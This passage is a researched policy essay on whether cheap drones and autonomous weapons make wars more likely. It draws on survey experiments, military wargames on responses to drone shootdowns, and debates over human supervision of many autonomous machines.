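- Other costs, such as money, civilian deaths and retaliation, must not restrain leaders just as well.
- The war must be optional, since a country under invasion will fight with whatever it has.

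The evidence for the first premise is mixed. American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. But Walsh and Schulzke also cite work by the political scientists Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, who found that Americans will tolerate deaths if they expect to win. In eight rounds of surveys about Iraq, fewer than 5 percent of respondents judged progress by the number of American casualties. If the public expects victory, a president may be able to win support for a war without replacing troops with machines.

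### What Americans think of drone strikes

In one of their experiments, Walsh and Schulzke showed 1,000 Americans pairs of imaginary attack plans and asked which they preferred. The plans varied at random in the weapon, the goal, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

| Change in the plan | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
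|---|---|
| Ground troops instead of drones | 7 points lower |
| Crewed aircraft instead of drones | 1 point lower (could be chance) |
| High instead of low civilian casualties | 16 points lower |
| High instead of low chance of success | 18 points higher |

Drones were more popular than ground troops, as the moral hazard argument predicts. But they were barely more popular than crewed aircraft, which American presidents have used freely for decades. Civilian casualties affected support more than twice as much as the choice between drones and troops.

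Walsh and Schulzke then tested moral hazard directly on about 1,150 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each read a news story about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Some stories described drones, some crewed aircraft and some ground troops. In half of the stories, the defense secretary thought alternatives to an American attack, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work, and in the other half that they would probably fail.

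When good alternatives were available, people were between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support an attack, whichever weapon the story described. The effect was slightly smaller for drones than for ground troops, but the groups were too small to show whether that difference was real. The experiment therefore counts against a strong version of the moral hazard argument, in which drones make people indifferent to peaceful options because an attack puts their side at so little risk, but it does not rule out a weak version.

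Later work cast doubt even on the basic preference for drones over troops that Walsh had found earlier. People who learn that the president has chosen drones may guess that the mission is too dangerous for soldiers, so they may be judging the mission more than the weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, addressed this by telling people that the choice between drones and ground troops was based on the weather. In three experiments, support was then the same for both. Still, the choice rarely depends on the weather in real life, and a president can tell voters that drones will keep soldiers safe.

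Other studies have found that the people who decide whether to attack, presidents and national security officials, are also readier to send drones than crewed aircraft. Barack Obama won office in 2008 promising to wind down large deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan, then expanded drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. The United States launched hundreds of strikes in countries where it had few or no ground troops, and it is hard to imagine any president ordering hundreds of commando raids there instead. That record suggests that drones make force more frequent and easier to continue, although we can't know what the United States would have done without them.

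### When the enemy shoots down a machine

A clash is only the first step toward a large war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

To find out whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same crisis with seven teams of three to five players, using 28 people with military experience. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The fictional country of Katunia had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighboring ally. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three, in an otherwise identical scenario, learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

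None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike on Katunia. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. An Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off," and two of the three teams would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

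Seven games are very few, but the result was unusually clear. All three teams that chose strikes were in the group that lost a crew. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, chance would have produced that split only once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who favored a stronger response to an attack on a crewed aircraft than on an uncrewed one, even when the pilot had been rescued.

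President Trump reasoned the same way in 2019, after Iran shot down a $130 million Navy drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference." The United States responded with a cyberattack.

This restraint has a drawback, because an enemy who expects a mild response has less reason to hold fire. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. Drones may therefore lead to more but less serious incidents. Lin-Greenberg (2025) makes a similar argument in *The Remote Revolution*, where he describes drones as adding rungs to the "escalation ladder," the series of steps by which a crisis grows into a war. He said in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that countries are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force,"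 but that the clashes "are not necessarily escalating."

Lucas Schleusener, writing about the book, cites Israel's drone operations against Hezbollah and in Syria as examples of force between a warning and a major attack. Azerbaijan's use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, another of the cases, fits the reassuring account less well because it was part of a full war over territory.

The wargames also covered only the loss of a single aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to respond more strongly if repeated losses begin to weaken its forces, and AUTOWARCOM is supposed to fight with machines it expects to lose in large numbers. The players were also responding to the loss of their own machine, so the wargames didn't test how a government responds when a drone attack kills its soldiers.

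### From Predators to cheap autonomous weapons

Nearly all this research concerns drones like the Predator, whose pilots can sit thousands of miles away. The pilots of Ukraine's cheapest drones lack that safety because they work near the front. A president could not use ordinary first-person-view drones against a distant country without first sending troops there. Moral hazard should therefore be a greater problem with long-range weapons such as LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, than with the $500 drones that made expendable weapons famous.

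Autonomy may make the public less willing to fight. Walsh and Schulzke did not test it, but they predicted that weapons that choose their own targets would be less popular than remotely piloted ones and would cancel any political benefit of drones. (One of the prominent opponents of autonomous weapons they listed in 2018 was Elon Musk, whose companies have since competed to supply software for drone swarms.)

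More recent surveys partly confirm the prediction. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). The uses ranged from studying satellite images for supply routes to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the last use least appropriate. The survey described it as a defense system, and people might like one built to attack even less.

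But the respondents did not reject military AI as a whole. The best predictor of their support was whether they thought AI benefits society. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to their views on the six uses taken together, although it lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. A government could therefore find the public fairly relaxed about AI that suggests targets, as long as a person seems to make the final decision.

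Public opinion on fully autonomous weapons also seems to depend on how well they work. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If the weapons become more accurate, or governments persuade people that they have, some resistance may fade.

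Autonomy may also spread responsibility more thinly. In three experiments on the American public, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found that people blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the drone became more autonomous. The published summary reports blame only for the operator. It leaves open the more important question of whether that blame moved to the president, which would give leaders more reason to be careful, or disappeared, which would give them less.

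### Supervising too many machines

A war could also begin or spread because nobody was properly watching the machines. This risk is separate from moral hazard because it doesn't depend on any leader wanting to fight.

People usually discuss human control of autonomous weapons in terms of "the loop," which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes as a general name for a decision-making process. With a human *in the loop*, the machine finds a target but can't fire until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine fires by itself unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the machine is active.

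Politicians often promise a human in the loop without saying which decisions that person will make. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* pointed out that a British armed forces minister insisted both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to take the human out when required.

Directive 3000.09 requires less than either phrase suggests. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person might meet that standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to send a weapon, without approving each shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing, training, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include certain systems that defend ships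 and bases against sudden attack.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* reads the directive as requiring human involvement in every operational engagement of AI-based systems. That is true only if the designers who built the weapon and the commander who authorized its use count as involved. A drone could pick its own target and attack it with no one watching and still comply. President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive had passed by the end of September 2026, but it isn't clear what, if anything, has changed.

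Many people who want humans to supervise the weapons have practical as well as moral reasons. Schwencke (2026) writes in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one." One practical reason is that software can fail without any sign of failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting program trained in one place may make high-confidence errors in another, and that an enemy can feed it misleading data. A human supervisor might catch an error such as a school bus labeled as a missile launcher.

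The person needs time to notice, though. If one operator oversees 20 drones, and every ten minutes each one needs approval to fire, the operator has 30 seconds for each decision. With 100 drones the operator has six seconds, and with 1,000 just over half a second. A military could hire more operators, but then it would lose much of the reduction in staff that it wanted from autonomy.

A human supervisor on the loop no longer delays the machine but can still be overloaded. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such supervision fails in real conditions because people tend to trust the machine, have too little time, and think far more slowly than it works. The Lieber Institute makes a similar criticism of approving targets in seconds, which it calls "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." These criticisms seem right for large numbers of fast decisions, but they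 are less convincing for a drone that circles over a single bridge for an hour, because its supervisor has plenty of time.

When only one side pauses for human review, the pause can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage," according to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*. *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, also in The Cipher Brief, argues that commanders will need autonomous weapons to survive and win, since machines can keep up the pressure when people would have to rest. It adds that the commander remains responsible for the mission. But holding a commander responsible afterward doesn't make a mistake easier to stop.

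Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that militaries should redesign human supervision for these speeds instead of abandoning it. His example is British targeting, in which a legal adviser asks whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser asks whether they should. A lawful strike might still anger a neighboring country or split an alliance. Software can help with the legal question, but the policy question depends on politics that may have changed that morning. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay with people.

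His distinction matters for escalation. The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargame stayed calm about the Predator because nobody had died. If a badly supervised swarm crossed a border and killed a foreign patrol, the other government would have to respond to the deaths with no easy way to tell whether the attack was an accident.

### What happens to soldiers and civilians

The best reason for using machines is that they keep soldiers alive. An army that clears a trench or carries ammunition with a robot may lose a robot where it would have lost a person. The argument that leaders should feel the harm of war can come close to saying that soldiers should die so that presidents will hesitate. Walsh and Schulzke write that some philosophers have suggested another benefit, that governments might be more willing to stop a massacre abroad if they didn't have to risk their own troops. But their respondents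 gave humanitarian missions the least support of the four kinds tested.

The effect of drone attacks on civilians depends largely on what the attacks replace. Critics blame American drone strikes for as many as 800 civilian deaths in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and some give much higher numbers. The US military estimated that about 66,000 civilians died in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. That figure includes people killed by insurgents and militias, so it isn't a fair measure of what American ground troops did. A drone campaign that replaces an invasion probably saves many lives, but when the alternative was to do nothing, every civilian it kills is an additional death.

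Safer soldiers may even make the public care more about foreign civilians. Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans gave more weight to civilian harm when no American soldiers were at risk. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which expected civilian casualties influenced support for a strike more than its effectiveness did. Concern for civilians could therefore replace some of the restraint that fear of military casualties used to provide. But voters can only react to deaths they hear about, and Walsh and Schulzke complain that Washington has said little about its drone strikes or the people they killed.

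Machines may not keep soldiers out of a long war. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, predicts that human passions will make wars between machines "easier to start, harder to finish, and just as messy for combatants and civilians." The essay disputes the belief that having more drones lets a country manage with fewer troops, though it doesn't oppose drones themselves. It argues that each side would still try to kill people, because human suffering affects a nation's will to fight far more than broken machines do.

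The essay compares today's enthusiasm for drones with President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, which was partly meant to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. Nuclear weapons did not prevent smaller wars or help much in fighting them, and by 1961 President Kennedy wanted more flexible forces. Forecasts that robots will replace soldiers also have a poor record. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the United States would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, but it still had well over a million people in uniform that year.

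Ukraine is the strongest evidence for this view. Both armies use drones on an unprecedented scale, yet soldiers are still dying in huge numbers. The armies use these expendable machines alongside soldiers in a war of attrition, so the second premise of the moral hazard argument, that machines replace soldiers, fails there.

A president who expected to lose only machines might start a war and find out too late that it needed troops. Responsible Statecraft asks what happens if the enemy defeats an army whose front rank is made up of robots. The country's leaders would have to give up or send in people, possibly with weapons designed to work without them. They would find it hard to give up after starting the war.

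### Deterrence and the other side's machines

Supporters of AUTOWARCOM reply that a large stock of cheap weapons would prevent wars. Beijing may doubt that an American president would risk an aircraft carrier and its 5,000 sailors for Taiwan, but it would have less reason to doubt a promise to send 5,000 drones. Lin-Greenberg also cites a proposal called "deterrence by detection," in which surveillance drones could help prevent war by watching for an enemy's preparations, so that nobody can count on surprise.

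This reply and the moral hazard argument both assume that leaders will risk machines more readily than people. A threat to use drones is believable because leaders are tempted to use them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the enemy. China could answer an American drone attack with missiles that kill Americans, so a president would still have a great deal to lose. Militant groups and weak states often couldn't retaliate that way, and past American drone campaigns have mostly been against such opponents.

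China can also build expendable machines, probably faster than the United States. It already flies surveillance drones over disputed waters in the East and South China Seas. If losing a drone matters little to Beijing, it can test Taiwan's defenses more often, and Taiwan can shoot down more of the drones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that neither side would go to war over one lost drone, but he tested a single loss, and such a rivalry could produce hundreds.
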